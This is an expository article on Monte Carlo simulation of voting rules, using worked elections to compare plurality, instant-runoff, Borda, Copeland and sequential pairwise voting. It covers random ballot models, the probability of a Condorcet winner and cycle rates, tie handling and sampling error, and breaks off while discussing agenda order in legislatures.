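# Monte Carlo comparison of voting rules on random ballots: the effect of the number of candidates and voters

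## Voting rules, random ballots and how disputes are counted

Social choice theory studies methods for turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. A voting rule is one such method, which takes the voters' ballots and returns a winner. When there are only two candidates, there is little dispute among theorists that majority rule should decide. With three or more, sensible rules can return different winners from the same ballots. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet were already arguing about this in eighteenth-century France, and later theorists have continued to construct examples of difficult elections.

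A constructed election can prove that two voting rules sometimes disagree, but it doesn't show how often they do. A Monte Carlo comparison estimates this by repeated random sampling. A computer generates thousands of random elections, applies several rules to each, and counts the elections in which the winners differ. In *Using simulation in the assessment of voting procedures*, Jiménez-Rolland, Macías-Ponce and Martínez-Álvarez argue that simulation is often the best guidance available, because general theorems about voting methods are hard to obtain. The number of disagreements depends heavily on how the researcher generates the ballots, and somewhat on how they handle ties.

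### Five rules on one set of ballots

A profile is the full set of ballots in one election. Each ballot ranks all the candidates from best to worst. Throughout, n is the number of voters and m is the number of candidates. There are m! = m × (m−1) × … × 1 possible rankings, so three candidates allow six and five allow 120.

A 55-voter election with five candidates is a classroom favourite. Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, put one to students and asked what lesson democracies should draw if reasonable methods elect different people. Jiménez-Rolland and colleagues use one in which the first places split 18, 12, 10, 9 and 6, as they do here:

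| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 18 | a > d > e > c > b |
| 12 | b > e > d > c > a |
| 10 | c > b > e > d > a |
| 9 | d > c > e > b > a |
| 4 | e > b > d > c > a |
| 2 | e > c > d > b > a |

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. That is a, with 18, although the other 37 voters all put a last.

The Hare rule, better known as instant-runoff voting, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of those ballots to the next surviving candidate ranked on it. Here e is eliminated first, with 6 ballots. Four go to b and two to c, which leaves a with 18, b with 16, c with 12 and d with 9. Next d is eliminated, and all nine ballots go to c, who now has 21. Now b is lowest with 16, and all of b's ballots rank c above a, so c, who started third, beats a by 37 to 18.

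With m candidates, the Borda count gives m−1 points for a first place, m−2 for a second, and so on down to 0 for last. With five candidates the points are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Candidate d gets 18×3 + 12×2 + 10×1 + 9×4 + 4×2 + 2×2 = 136, and e gets 134. The others are well behind, so d wins by two points. Borda and plurality are both scoring rules, which give fixed points for each position on a ballot and add them up. Plurality gives 1 for a first place and 0 for everything else.

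The two remaining rules depend on the head-to-head contests. Each entry in the table below is the number of voters who prefer the row candidate to the column candidate, so 28 or more is a majority.

| | a | b | c | d | e | Borda points | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 | 0 |
| b | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 | 1 |
| c | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 | 2 |
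| d | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 136 | 3 |
| e | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 134 | 4 |

Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most of these contests, and a tie usually counts as half a win. Candidate e wins all four and is elected. Some authors subtract losses from wins instead, which ranks the candidates in the same order.

In sequential pairwise voting, the first two candidates in a fixed order face each other, and the majority winner of each contest faces the next candidate. Horan (2021) calls this the Anglo-American agenda. With the candidates in alphabetical order, b beats a by 37 to 18, c beats b by 39 to 16, d beats c by 43 to 12, and e beats d by 28 to 27, so e wins again.

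The five rules elect four different winners. The remaining candidate, b, would win a run-off between the two candidates with the most first places, beating a by 37 to 18. If the run-off replaces one of the pairwise rules, every method elects a different winner. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* presents its own 55-voter election in this form.

The table also explains why some rules elect d and others elect e. A candidate's Borda score equals the sum of that candidate's row, because each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Borda therefore takes the size of each victory into account, while Copeland counts only the number of victories. Candidate e wins more contests, one of them by a single vote, and d wins fewer by larger margins. If one of the twelve voters in the second row of ballots swapped e and d, d would beat e by 28 to 27,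 and Copeland and sequential pairwise voting would both elect d, as Borda already does. Random elections can easily produce contests this close, and some rules are much more sensitive to them than others.

### Condorcet winners and majority cycles

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in head-to-head majority contests. In the 55-voter election, the Condorcet winner is e. An election can have at most one, since two Condorcet winners would each have to beat the other.

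Copeland always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, because no other candidate can win every pairwise contest. Sequential pairwise voting does too, whatever the order of the contests, because a Condorcet winner survives every round of any knockout tournament, as Johnson (2005) observes in *Voting Systems*. The other three rules do not always do so, and in the example none of them elects e, the Condorcet winner. Plurality does worst, electing the one candidate who loses every pairwise contest.

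Often enough there is no Condorcet winner to find. Jiménez-Rolland and colleagues give a case with 21 voters and three candidates in which a beats b by 14 to 7, b beats c by 15 to 6, and c beats a by 13 to 8. This is a majority cycle: a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Ballots that produce these margins are

- 8 voters with a > b > c,
- 7 voters with b > c > a,
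- 6 voters with c > a > b.

No single voter here is inconsistent. The cycle arises because a different pair of groups makes up the majority each time.

On this profile, plurality elects a, with 8 first places. Hare removes c, whose ballots pass to a, and a wins 14 to 7. Borda ties a and b at 22 points each, with c at 19. Copeland ties all three candidates, with one win each. Sequential pairwise voting in alphabetical order elects c, because a eliminates b and then loses to c; in a cycle of three, whichever candidate enters last wins. Copeland and sequential pairwise voting can therefore disagree when there is no Condorcet winner, although they always agree when there is one. On random ballots, cycles become more common as the number of candidates rises.

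### The procedure

*In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) lists what a voting simulation has to specify: the number of voters, the number of candidates, the voters' preferences, the voting rule, and how voters behave under it. Most comparisons of winners make the simplest assumption about behaviour, that everyone votes sincerely, so each ballot is the voter's true ranking and the winners can be computed directly.

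1. Fix n, m, the model that generates ballots, and the number of elections N.
2. Draw one profile from the model.
3. Apply every rule to that profile.
4. Record the winner or winners under each rule, and whether the profile has a Condorcet winner.
5. Go back to step 2 until there are N profiles, then divide each count by N.
6. Change n, m or the ballot model and start again.

In *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote*, McCune, Martin and colleagues (2023) used this procedure to study elections that fill several seats. They compared two methods. The single transferable vote extends Hare to several seats and aims at proportional representation. The other method, used in some Utah cities, runs Hare to fill one seat, deletes the winner from all the ballots, and runs Hare again for the next seat. They set n at 1,001, varied m from 3 to 6, and tried every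 number of seats from two to m−1. For each combination, they generated 100,000 elections under each of two ballot models, for a total of two million. They stopped at six candidates because they ran out of computing time.

When ballots were drawn at random from all rankings, the two methods elected the same committee in 78.8% of elections with three candidates and two seats, but in only 37.9% with six candidates and four seats. The number of voters had little effect in the range tested, as repeating the simulations with 501 and 801 voters changed these figures by only a percentage point or two. These results are for two particular committee rules and may not hold for single-winner elections or very small electorates.

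### Drawing random ballots

Social choice theorists call a method of generating profiles a culture. The most common is the impartial culture (IC), in which each voter independently draws one of the m! rankings with equal probability. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, trace it to a 1952 work by Guilbaud on how often majority cycles arise. They reviewed papers from three large artificial intelligence conferences, nearly all from 2010 to 2023, and found IC in 54.6% of those that ran experiments on ranked ballots. They also report general agreement that IC does not produce realistic elections. Its advantage is that it has no parameters to set, so every study that uses it draws from the same distribution and results are comparable across studies.

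An IC ballot is a random shuffle of the m candidates. To draw one, a program starts with the candidates in any order and swaps the one in last place with one picked at random from all m places (possibly itself). It then swaps the one in the next-to-last place with one picked at random from the first m−1 places, and continues to the top. There are m × (m−1) × … × 1 equally likely sequences of swaps, one for each ranking. If every place could instead swap with any of the m places, three candidates would give 27 equally likely sequences. These can't be divided evenly among the six rankings, so some rankings would come up more often than others and the ballots would no longer be IC.

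The impartial anonymous culture (IAC) is based on how many voters chose each ranking, regardless of who cast which ballot. Every possible list of these m! counts is equally likely. *Map of Elections* (2024) credits the idea to Kuga and Nagatani in 1974 and Fishburn and Gehrlein in 1978.

With three voters and three candidates, IC has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. Johnson reports that 12 of them (5.6%) contain a majority cycle. Under IAC there are 56 equally likely lists of counts, and two of them (3.6%) contain a cycle. All three voters submit the same ranking in 6 of the 216 profiles under IC (2.8%) but in 6 of the 56 lists under IAC (10.7%). IAC makes lopsided electorates more likely because it gives a list with all three voters on a > b > c the same probability as a list with three different rankings. Under IC, the second list is six times as likely, because six profiles produce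 it.

One way to draw an IAC profile, called stars and bars, starts with a row of n + m! − 1 empty slots. Bars go in m! − 1 slots chosen at random, and stars fill the remaining n. The number of stars before the first bar is the number of voters with the first ranking, the number between the first and second bars is the number with the second ranking, and so on. Each placement of the bars gives a different list of counts, so all lists are equally likely. With 21 voters and three candidates, there are 26 slots and 5 bars, so there are 65,780 possible lists. With the rankings in alphabetical order (abc, acb, bac, bca, cab, cba), the cyclic profile above appears as eight stars, three bars, seven stars, a bar, six stars and a bar.

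Bars become unwieldy when m is large, since ten candidates already allow more than 3.6 million rankings. The alternative is an urn that starts with one copy of each ranking. Each voter draws a ranking at random, records it as their ballot, and returns it with one extra copy. After k voters, the urn holds the m! original rankings and k extra copies. A program can therefore simulate the next draw without storing the whole urn, by generating a fresh IC ballot with probability m!/(m! + k) and otherwise copying one of the k earlier ballots at random.

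A short proof shows that this yields IAC. Suppose v₁ voters end up with the first ranking, v₂ with the second, and so on. For any particular order of voters, the numerators of the successive draws multiply to v₁! × v₂! × …, and the denominators to m! × (m!+1) × … × (m!+n−1). The number of orders that lead to the same counts is n!/(v₁! × v₂! × …). Multiplying the probability of one order by the number of orders cancels the v's, so every list of counts has the same probability.

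Boehmer and colleagues describe a general form of the urn, in which each drawn ballot goes back with α × m! extra copies. Setting the parameter α to 0 gives IC, setting it to 1/m! gives IAC, and larger values make voters resemble one another more.

The choice between IC and IAC matters more for some questions than for others. McCune and colleagues consider how often one of three candidates has an outright majority of first places in a very large electorate. This happens about 9/16 of the time under IAC and practically never under IC, because IC voters rank the candidates independently and at random. With 1,001 IC voters, each candidate gets about 334 first places on average, give or take 15, well short of the 501 needed for a majority. Yet the same researchers found that the two models gave broadly similar figures for how often their two committee rules agreed. Boehmer and colleagues also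 regard IC and IAC as generally very similar unless there are very few candidates. With eight candidates and 96 voters, the IAC urn starts with 40,320 slips and gains fewer than a hundred, so its draws stay close to IC.

In a spatial model, the program places voters and candidates at random points on a line, in a square or in a space of more dimensions, and each voter ranks the candidates by distance, nearest first. If three candidates are on a line from 0 to 1, with a at 0.2, b at 0.5 and c at 0.9, a voter at 0.6 ranks b first, then c, then a. No voter puts b last, so two of the six rankings never occur. If voters are spread evenly over the line, the other four rankings, abc, bac, bca and cba, have probabilities of 35%, 20%, 15% and 30%. The ballots are therefore related through the candidates' positions, which IC rules out by design. Laslier recalls that on a line with an odd number of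 voters there is always a Condorcet winner, the candidate nearest to the median voter. With two or more dimensions there may not be one. Unlike IC, a spatial model also requires choosing the number of dimensions and the distribution of the points, so two studies that both use "a spatial model" may be using different ones.

### What the studies count

The agreement rate between two rules is the share of simulated elections in which they choose the same winner. Five rules make ten pairs, and on the 55-voter profile only one pair, Copeland and sequential pairwise voting, chooses the same winner.

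A stricter measure is the share of profiles on which all the rules choose the same winner. Profiles on which at least one rule chooses differently are called disputed outcomes. Each measure limits the possible values of the other but does not determine it. If three rules agree pairwise 80% of the time, all three agree on between 70% and 80% of profiles, depending on whether their disagreements fall on the same elections. Adding a rule to a comparison cannot lower the number of disputes, so a study of six rules will tend to report more of them than a study of three, even if both use identical ballots.

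Condorcet efficiency is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which a given rule elects that candidate. It excludes elections without a Condorcet winner, which can be numerous. McCune and colleagues used an analogous measure for committees, where every member must beat every outsider. With six candidates, three seats and IC ballots, such a committee existed in only about 42% of their elections. The Utah method chose that committee in 86.0% of the elections that had one, and the single transferable vote did so in 41.3%.

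Copeland always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, so how often plurality agrees with Copeland depends partly on plurality's efficiency. Let C be the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner, E the efficiency of plurality, and A the rate at which the two rules agree on the remaining profiles. Their overall agreement rate is C×E + (1−C)×A. If C is 0.9, E is 0.7 and A is 0.5, the rate is 0.68. If agreement drops as candidates are added, plurality may be missing more Condorcet winners, or fewer profiles may have one, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

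Not everyone considers low efficiency a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an objection by the mathematician Donald Saari, using Condorcet's own example of 81 voters. In this example, a beats b by 41 to 40 and also beats c, but Borda elects b. Saari removes groups of voters whose rankings form balanced cycles, arguing that their opinions cancel out. Of the 48 voters who remain, 28 rank b first and 20 rank a first. A count of disputes measures only how often the choice of rule matters, so it cannot settle which rule chose well.

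A comparison of voting rules has to specify how it handles ties. When every voter ranks all the candidates, an odd n prevents tied head-to-head contests, which is why Laslier always uses one. Ties in points or in contests won can still occur, as they did under two rules in the 21-voter example. On that profile, plurality elects a alone, while Borda has a and b tied for first. A program that breaks ties alphabetically records agreement between the two rules, one that breaks them at random records agreement half the time, and one that requires identical sets of winners records a dispute. A researcher can also discard the profile, which changes the denominator of the dispute rate.

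Ties are a bigger problem under Hare, because they can occur in the middle of the count. Suppose 5 voters rank a > b > c, 3 rank b > c > a and 3 rank c > b > a. Candidates b and c tie for the fewest first places. The version of Hare in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy removes all the lowest candidates at once, so a wins. If only c is removed, b beats a by 6 to 5, and if only b is removed, c beats a by the same score. What most people would call one rule can therefore elect any of the three candidates, and tie handling can visibly change published agreement rates. McCune and colleagues count two committees as different only when neither method produced a tie. Under IAC with six candidates and five seats, the committees matched in 46.6% of elections and differed in 50.0%. The remaining 3.4% must be elections with a tie, because each committee leaves out only one candidate and so the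 committees can't differ in any other way.

### Sampling error, and why the rules should share their profiles

A simulated frequency is an estimate, and a second run with new random numbers would give a slightly different one. Suppose the true share of profiles on which two rules agree is p. If each simulated election is scored 1 when the rules agree and 0 when they don't, the score has variance p(1−p). Averaging the scores of N independent elections divides the variance by N, so the standard error, the typical sampling error of the estimate, is √(p(1−p)/N).

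For p = 0.7 and N = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.21/1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.4 percentage points. For N = 10,000 it is 0.0046, or about half a point. Halving the standard error takes four times as many elections. Roughly 95% of runs give an estimate within two standard errors of the true value, so a reported 70% suggests a true value of about 67% to 73% with 1,000 elections and 69% to 71% with 10,000.

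Both sample sizes are common. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) draws 1,000 profiles for each combination of m and n, and *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) draws 10,000 for each setting. Neither paper estimates agreement rates, but a study that did so with the same number of elections, N, would have the errors just given. Adding voters to each election changes the quantity being estimated but does not make the estimate more precise.

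For a conditional measure such as Condorcet efficiency, N counts only the elections that meet the condition. McCune and colleagues found a Condorcet committee in 42% of their elections, which still leaves plenty of observations, about 42,000. Small runs are unreliable for measuring rare events. With four candidates, two seats and IC ballots, their two methods chose committees with no member in common in 0.08% of elections, or about 80 in 100,000. A run of 1,000 would most likely have included one such election or none.

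The standard error measures only random sampling error. A million simulated IC elections are enough to estimate frequencies under IC to within a twentieth of a percentage point, but a larger sample does not make the simulated elections more like real ones.

Step 3 of the procedure applies every rule to the same profile, which makes the comparison between rules more precise. Suppose one rule has a Condorcet efficiency of 70% and another 72%. If each gets its own 1,000 qualifying profiles, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, as large as the difference itself. If both rules instead get the same 1,000 profiles, and the better rule alone succeeds on 4% of them and the worse rule alone on 2%, the profiles on which both succeed or both fail cancel out of the comparison. The standard error then falls to about 0.8 points, which is small enough to give a usable answer with the same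 number of elections.

Two rules can agree or disagree only about the same election, so agreement rates require shared profiles by definition. If plurality were run on two separate sets of five-candidate IC profiles and the results compared election by election, the winners would match about one time in five, and plurality would appear to disagree with itself about 80% of the time.

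## How often majorities form a cycle: the Johns Hopkins simulations

The share of profiles without a Condorcet winner is an upper bound on how often Copeland and sequential pairwise voting disagree. It is also a good first test of a simulation, because mathematicians have calculated its exact value for many combinations of n and m.

The Johns Hopkins simulations (2025) measured how often 13 voting rules break the conditions in Arrow's theorem, with three to six candidates and 3 to 10,000 voters. For each combination, the researchers drew 10,000 profiles under IC and another 10,000 under IAC. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One is transitivity, which means that if the electorate ranks a above b and b above c, it must rank a above c. Another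 is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which lets the collective order of a and b depend only on how each voter orders a and b. The others are that the collective ranking must respect unanimous preferences and that no voter can be a dictator.

Twelve of the rules always produce a proper ranking. The exception, pairwise majority, gives only the result of each head-to-head contest, and these results can form a cycle. The table shows the percentage of profiles in which a cycle occurred.

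| Voters | IC, m=3 | IC, m=4 | IC, m=5 | IC, m=6 | IAC, m=3 | IAC, m=4 | IAC, m=5 | IAC, m=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 17.1 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 3.6 | 15.0 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| 4 | 30.7 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 95.5 | 23.7 | 60.6 | 85.1 | 95.5 |
| 10 | 23.8 | 54.7 | 79.0 | 92.5 | 15.5 | 48.9 | 77.5 | 92.3 |
| 30 | 17.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 9.6 | 35.9 | 66.5 | 85.6 |
| 100 | 13.1 | 36.0 | 60.1 | 78.9 | 7.2 | 28.5 | 56.1 | 78.2 |
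| 10,000 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 48.9 | 68.6 | 6.3 | 24.1 | 46.7 | 67.1 |

The standard error is at most half a percentage point, so sampling error explains very little of the pattern. The percentages in every row rise steeply with the number of candidates. Three candidates form only one triple that might cycle, while six form 20, and a cycle in any one triple prevents a consistent majority ranking.

The top left cell is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a among three voters. Each result needs at least two supporters, so the three results need at least six in total. No ranking agrees with all three results, so each voter must support exactly two. One voter must therefore have a > b > c, another b > c > a, and the third c > a > b. These rankings can be assigned to the three voters in six ways, and the reverse cycle adds six more. This gives the 12 cyclic profiles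 in 216 that Johnson reports, or 5.56%, and the IC simulation returned 5.54%. Under IAC the exact rate is 2 lists in 56, or 3.57%, and the simulation returned the same figure.

### Ties with an even number of voters

Four voters cannot produce a majority cycle among three candidates, even though the IC rate jumps from 5.5% to 30.7% when a fourth voter is added. Each of the cycle's three results would need three votes, or nine in all, but each voter can support at most two of the results, for a total of eight.

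Four voters ranking three candidates can produce ties. If two voters rank a > c > b and the other two rank b > a > c, candidate b ties with both a and c, yet all four voters prefer a to c. A transitive ranking would have to put a and c level too, so the simulation records a violation. Such violations, none of which involves a cycle, occur in 396 of the 1,296 possible profiles under IC (30.6%) and 30 of the 126 lists under IAC (23.8%). These figures closely match the simulated 30.7% and 23.7%.

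Apart from 3, every electorate size in the table is even, so contests can tie. Under IC, any given contest ties 37.5% of the time with 4 voters, 24.6% with 10, 8.0% with 100 and 0.8% with 10,000. The three-candidate rate falls from 23.8% at 10 voters to 9.2% at 10,000 because ties become rarer. The researchers list this decline among their main observations, and it is correct for the even electorates they ran, but cycles themselves become more common. They are impossible with 4 voters and occur in roughly 8.4% of profiles with 10,000, where ties account for the other 0.8 points of the 9.2% rate. In odd electorates, where no contest can tie, the three-candidate rate rises with the number of voters, from 5.6% with 3 voters to 6.9% with 5, 8.2% with 15 and 8.8% in the limit.

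The same parity effect appears in the chance that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) show that under IC with n voters, a candidate's chance of being the Condorcet winner equals a constant, plus a term proportional to 1/√n, plus something of order 1/n. The 1/√n term is zero when n is odd and negative when n is even. With three candidates and even n, it lowers the chance that anyone is the Condorcet winner by about 1.2/√n. There is therefore a Condorcet winner about 91% of the time with 101 voters, but about 80% of the time with 100.

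So comparing rules with 100 voters is quite a different experiment from comparing them with 101, at least for rules that depend on head-to-head results. The Johns Hopkins table would have been more useful if it had included 5, 11, 31 and 101 voters alongside the even numbers.

### Intransitive outcomes and missing Condorcet winners

With three candidates and an odd number of voters, the outcome is intransitive exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. In other cases, an outcome can be intransitive with a Condorcet winner or transitive without one.

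With an even number of voters, a transitive outcome may have no Condorcet winner, because candidates a and b can tie while both beat c. With four IC voters and three candidates, the outcome is intransitive 30.6% of the time, but there is no Condorcet winner 55.6% of the time.

With four or more candidates, an intransitive outcome can still have a Condorcet winner. For example, candidate a can beat every other candidate while b, c and d form a cycle. This matters when comparing winners, because Copeland and sequential pairwise voting still elect a despite the cycle among the losers.

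*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) gives separate figures for full transitivity and for having a Condorcet winner in very large IC electorates. With four candidates, 74.0% of elections are fully transitive and 82.5% have a Condorcet winner, so about a third of the intransitive elections still have a winner. With five candidates, the figures are 52.7% and 74.9%, so close to half of the intransitive elections have one. The 68.6% in the bottom row of the Johns Hopkins table is therefore less alarming than it looks. With six candidates and a very large electorate, only about 31.5% of IC profiles have no Condorcet winner.

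Harrison-Trainor also collects exact probabilities that a Condorcet winner exists, which several researchers calculated from the late 1960s onward. These are percentages under IC, for odd n:

| Voters | m=3 | m=4 | m=5 | m=6 | m=7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 76.1 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 74.9 | 70.4 |
| 7 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| 9 | 92.2 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 71.9 | 67.0 |
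| 15 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Limit | 91.2 | 82.5 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 63.1 |

With ten candidates the limit is 51.1%. The number of candidates matters much more than the number of voters. Going from 15 voters to infinitely many lowers the percentage by less than three points in any column, while adding a fourth candidate lowers it by between five and nine.

The second column follows exactly from the first. A fourth candidate doubles the chance that there is no Condorcet winner, from 5.6% to 11.1% with 3 voters and from 8.8% to 17.5% in the limit. May found this relation in 1971. To prove it, let q₂ be the probability that candidate a beats two given rivals and q₃ the probability that a beats three. Reversing every ballot leaves IC unchanged, so a is as likely to lose to all three rivals as to beat all three. By inclusion and exclusion, the probability of losing to all three is 1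 − 3/2 + 3q₂ − q₃. Setting this equal to q₃ gives 2q₃ = 3q₂ − 1/2. The probability of a Condorcet winner is 3q₂ with three candidates and 4q₃ with four, so the four-candidate probability is one less than twice the three-candidate probability. The proof needs n to be odd because it assumes that a loses every contest it does not win.

IAC is a little kinder to majorities. For three candidates and odd n, the probability of a Condorcet winner under IAC is

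15(n+3)² / (16(n+2)(n+4)).

This gives 96.4% with 3 voters and 94.0% with 15, and it approaches 15/16, or 93.75%, as the number of voters grows. The corresponding limit for intransitive outcomes is 6.25%, close to the simulated rate of 6.3% at 10,000 voters.

### Where 91.2% comes from

With three candidates there are three pairwise contests, which have eight possible patterns of results. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so a Condorcet winner would exist 75% of the time if all eight were equally likely. The true figure is much higher because the results of the contests are correlated.

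Each voter counts as +1 if they rank a above b and −1 if they rank b above a, and the sum of these scores is a's margin over b. The same scoring for a and c gives a's margin over c. A voter's two scores agree in the four of the six rankings where a is first or last, and differ in the two where a is in the middle. The average product of the scores is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3, which is the correlation between the two margins, so a candidate who beats one rival is more likely to beat the other.

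By the central limit theorem, the margins in a large electorate behave like normal random variables with that correlation. Two such variables with correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For ρ = 1/3 this is 0.3041. Any of the three candidates could win both contests, so the probability that one of them does is three times this, or 0.9123. With ρ = 0 the same calculation gives the 75%.

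The effect is stronger with four candidates. Of the 64 possible patterns of pairwise results, 24 are rankings, so if all patterns were equally likely, 37.5% of elections would be transitive. The actual figure is 74%. Harrison-Trainor proves more generally that among sets of margins of the same overall size, the more cyclic ones are less likely. IC produces more cycles than most other ballot models, but having voters submit rankings is enough to prevent most of the cycles that would occur if each pairwise result were decided by a coin toss.

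Because the margins are normal, a simulation can also draw all m(m−1)/2 of them directly from the right normal distribution instead of drawing and counting 10,000 ballots. Harrison-Trainor used this method to generate a million elections for each of several numbers of candidates, up to 20. It works for Copeland, sequential pairwise voting and Borda, which need only the margins, but not for plurality or Hare, which depend on who is first on each ballot.

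The same reasoning explains why the IC and IAC results in the Johns Hopkins table grow more alike as the number of candidates increases. In a very large IAC electorate, the share of voters holding each ranking is itself random, and with m candidates a margin is the sum of all m! shares, each with a plus or minus sign. Three candidates give only six shares, too few for their sum to be approximately normal. Six candidates give 720, and the margins are then distributed very much like IC margins, including their correlations. At 10,000 voters, the two models' rates differ by almost three percentage points with three candidates, where both are below 10%, and by only a point and a half with six, where both are near 70%.

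### Many candidates

For more than three candidates the margins can be split into a shared part and separate parts. Candidate a's margins over the m−1 rivals all have correlation 1/3 with one another, as if each combined one draw of luck common to all of a's contests with another draw belonging to that contest alone. Once the common draw is fixed, the contests are independent, and a's chance of winning all of them is a single probability raised to the power m−1. Averaging over the common draw gives a formula that Caizergues and colleagues credit to May. In a very large electorate, a given candidate is the Condorcet winner with probability

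(1/√π) ∫ e^(−u²) (1 − Φ(u))^(m−1) du,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the integral runs over all real u. Multiplying by m gives the chance that anyone is. For 100 candidates this comes to about 9%.

The probability that a Condorcet winner exists goes to zero as candidates are added. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, determined how fast for any fixed odd number of voters. The problem had been open for about fifty years, except for the three-voter case, which May had solved. With 2k−1 voters and m candidates, the probability shrinks in proportion to m^(−(k−1)/k). For three voters, it is about 2.78/√m when m is large, so quadrupling the number of candidates halves it.

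A rough version of the argument shows where the exponent comes from. Let every voter give every candidate a random number between 0 and 1 and rank the lowest number first, which produces IC ballots. Suppose there are three voters, and they give candidate a the small numbers x, y and z. A rival beats a if at least two voters give the rival a lower number, which happens with probability close to xy + xz + yz. To beat about m rivals, a needs this sum to be around 1/m or less, so x, y and z each have to be around 1/√m or less. All three are that small with probability around m^(−3/2), so the probability that one of the m candidates beats all the others is around m × m^(−3/2) = m^(−1/2).

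With 5 voters the exponent is −2/3, with 7 it is −3/4, and it approaches −1 as voters are added. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, reaches nearly the same place from the other side, letting voters and candidates grow together. If n is much larger than m⁴, the probability is at most of order

√(log m) × log log m / m + m²/√n.

This improves on two earlier bounds, by Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari and by de Panafieu. Ignoring logarithms, the first term is 1/m. The second term is a generous allowance for using the normal approximation. With 10 candidates and 10,000 voters it is already of order 1, so the bound is uninformative. Pittel's result concerns the limit, and the exact table and May's integral are more useful for elections of the size people simulate.

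Sauermann proves that IC does not give the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner, so it can't serve as a guaranteed worst case. Gehrlein, who wrote the standard book on the subject, argued for something close to the claim that it does. When voters draw independently from the same distribution, the chance is lowest if that distribution gives probability 1/m to each of m rankings that are rotations of the same list. For three candidates these are a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Such a distribution is hard to imagine in a real electorate. Three voters drawing from it have no Condorcet winner only if they draw three different rankings, which has probability 6/27, so a winner exists 77.8% of the time, against 94.4% under IC. As voters are added, the probability of a winner falls exponentially towards zero under this distribution but levels off at 91.2% under IC.

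### Rearranging the other candidates

The other main measure in the Johns Hopkins simulations is how often rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. For each pair of candidates in a profile, the program recorded which one the rule ranked higher. It then generated 500 new profiles, keeping the number of voters who preferred each candidate in the pair the same and letting everything else vary. If the rule ranked the pair differently in any of the new profiles, the original profile counted as a violation.

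Nearly every rule fails the independence test. Plurality violated independence on every profile at every size. Borda did so on 84.1% of three-candidate IAC profiles with 100 voters and on 99.9% with four candidates. Pairwise majority never violates independence, because each of its results depends on only one pair of candidates. It therefore had the lowest combined rate of violations.

These rates are a poor measure of how often an election would turn out differently. A profile with six candidates has 15 pairs and therefore 7,500 chances to fail, some of them involving very different ballots. A swap between fourth and fifth place also counts as much as a change of winner. And a test that almost every profile fails can't distinguish between the rules.

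The figures are higher than those in Dougherty and Heckelman's *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions* (2020), the three-candidate study that the Johns Hopkins researchers were extending. For Copeland under IAC, the difference is around 20 percentage points. The two studies searched for violations differently, and Dougherty and Heckelman incorrectly held that Copeland cannot violate independence when a majority of voters submit the same ranking. When two voters rank a > b > c and one ranks b > c > a, Copeland ranks a above b. If one of the first two switches to c > a > b, no voter has changed the order of a and b, but the three candidates now form a cycle and Copeland ties them all. In a very large IAC electorate with three candidates, one ranking has an outright majority with probability 6 × (1/2)⁵, or 18.75%. If the earlier procedure recorded no violations in any of those elections,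 that would account for most of the difference.

A comment in *devVoteR_Keiths_arrow2_anes.R*, a development version of the earlier study's code, contains a similar warning that plurality is expected to violate independence on every profile but the procedure "may not capture that". The newer method can also miss violations, because 500 random profiles are a tiny sample of the possible ones when there are many voters, so its rates are, if anything, still too low.

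## When the order of votes decides: Copeland and sequential pairwise voting

Copeland and sequential pairwise voting use only the results of head-to-head contests, and both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. When there isn't one, the winner of sequential pairwise voting depends on the order of the contests, while Copeland, which doesn't use an order, often ends in a tie.

### Three orders, three winners

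In the 21-voter cycle, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Sequential pairwise voting can run in three ways, since swapping the first two candidates changes nothing:

| First contest | Survivor | Last to enter | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | c | c |
| a against c | c | b | b |
| b against c | b | a | a |

The last candidate to enter wins every time. Whoever sets the order picks the winner, and no voter has to change a ballot.

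Legislatures face this problem when they use sequential pairwise voting, which they call the amendment procedure. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) study it in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*. It is used in the US Congress and the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. The order of votes may follow the dates of submission or a convention such as taking the status quo last, or the speaker or the government may choose it.

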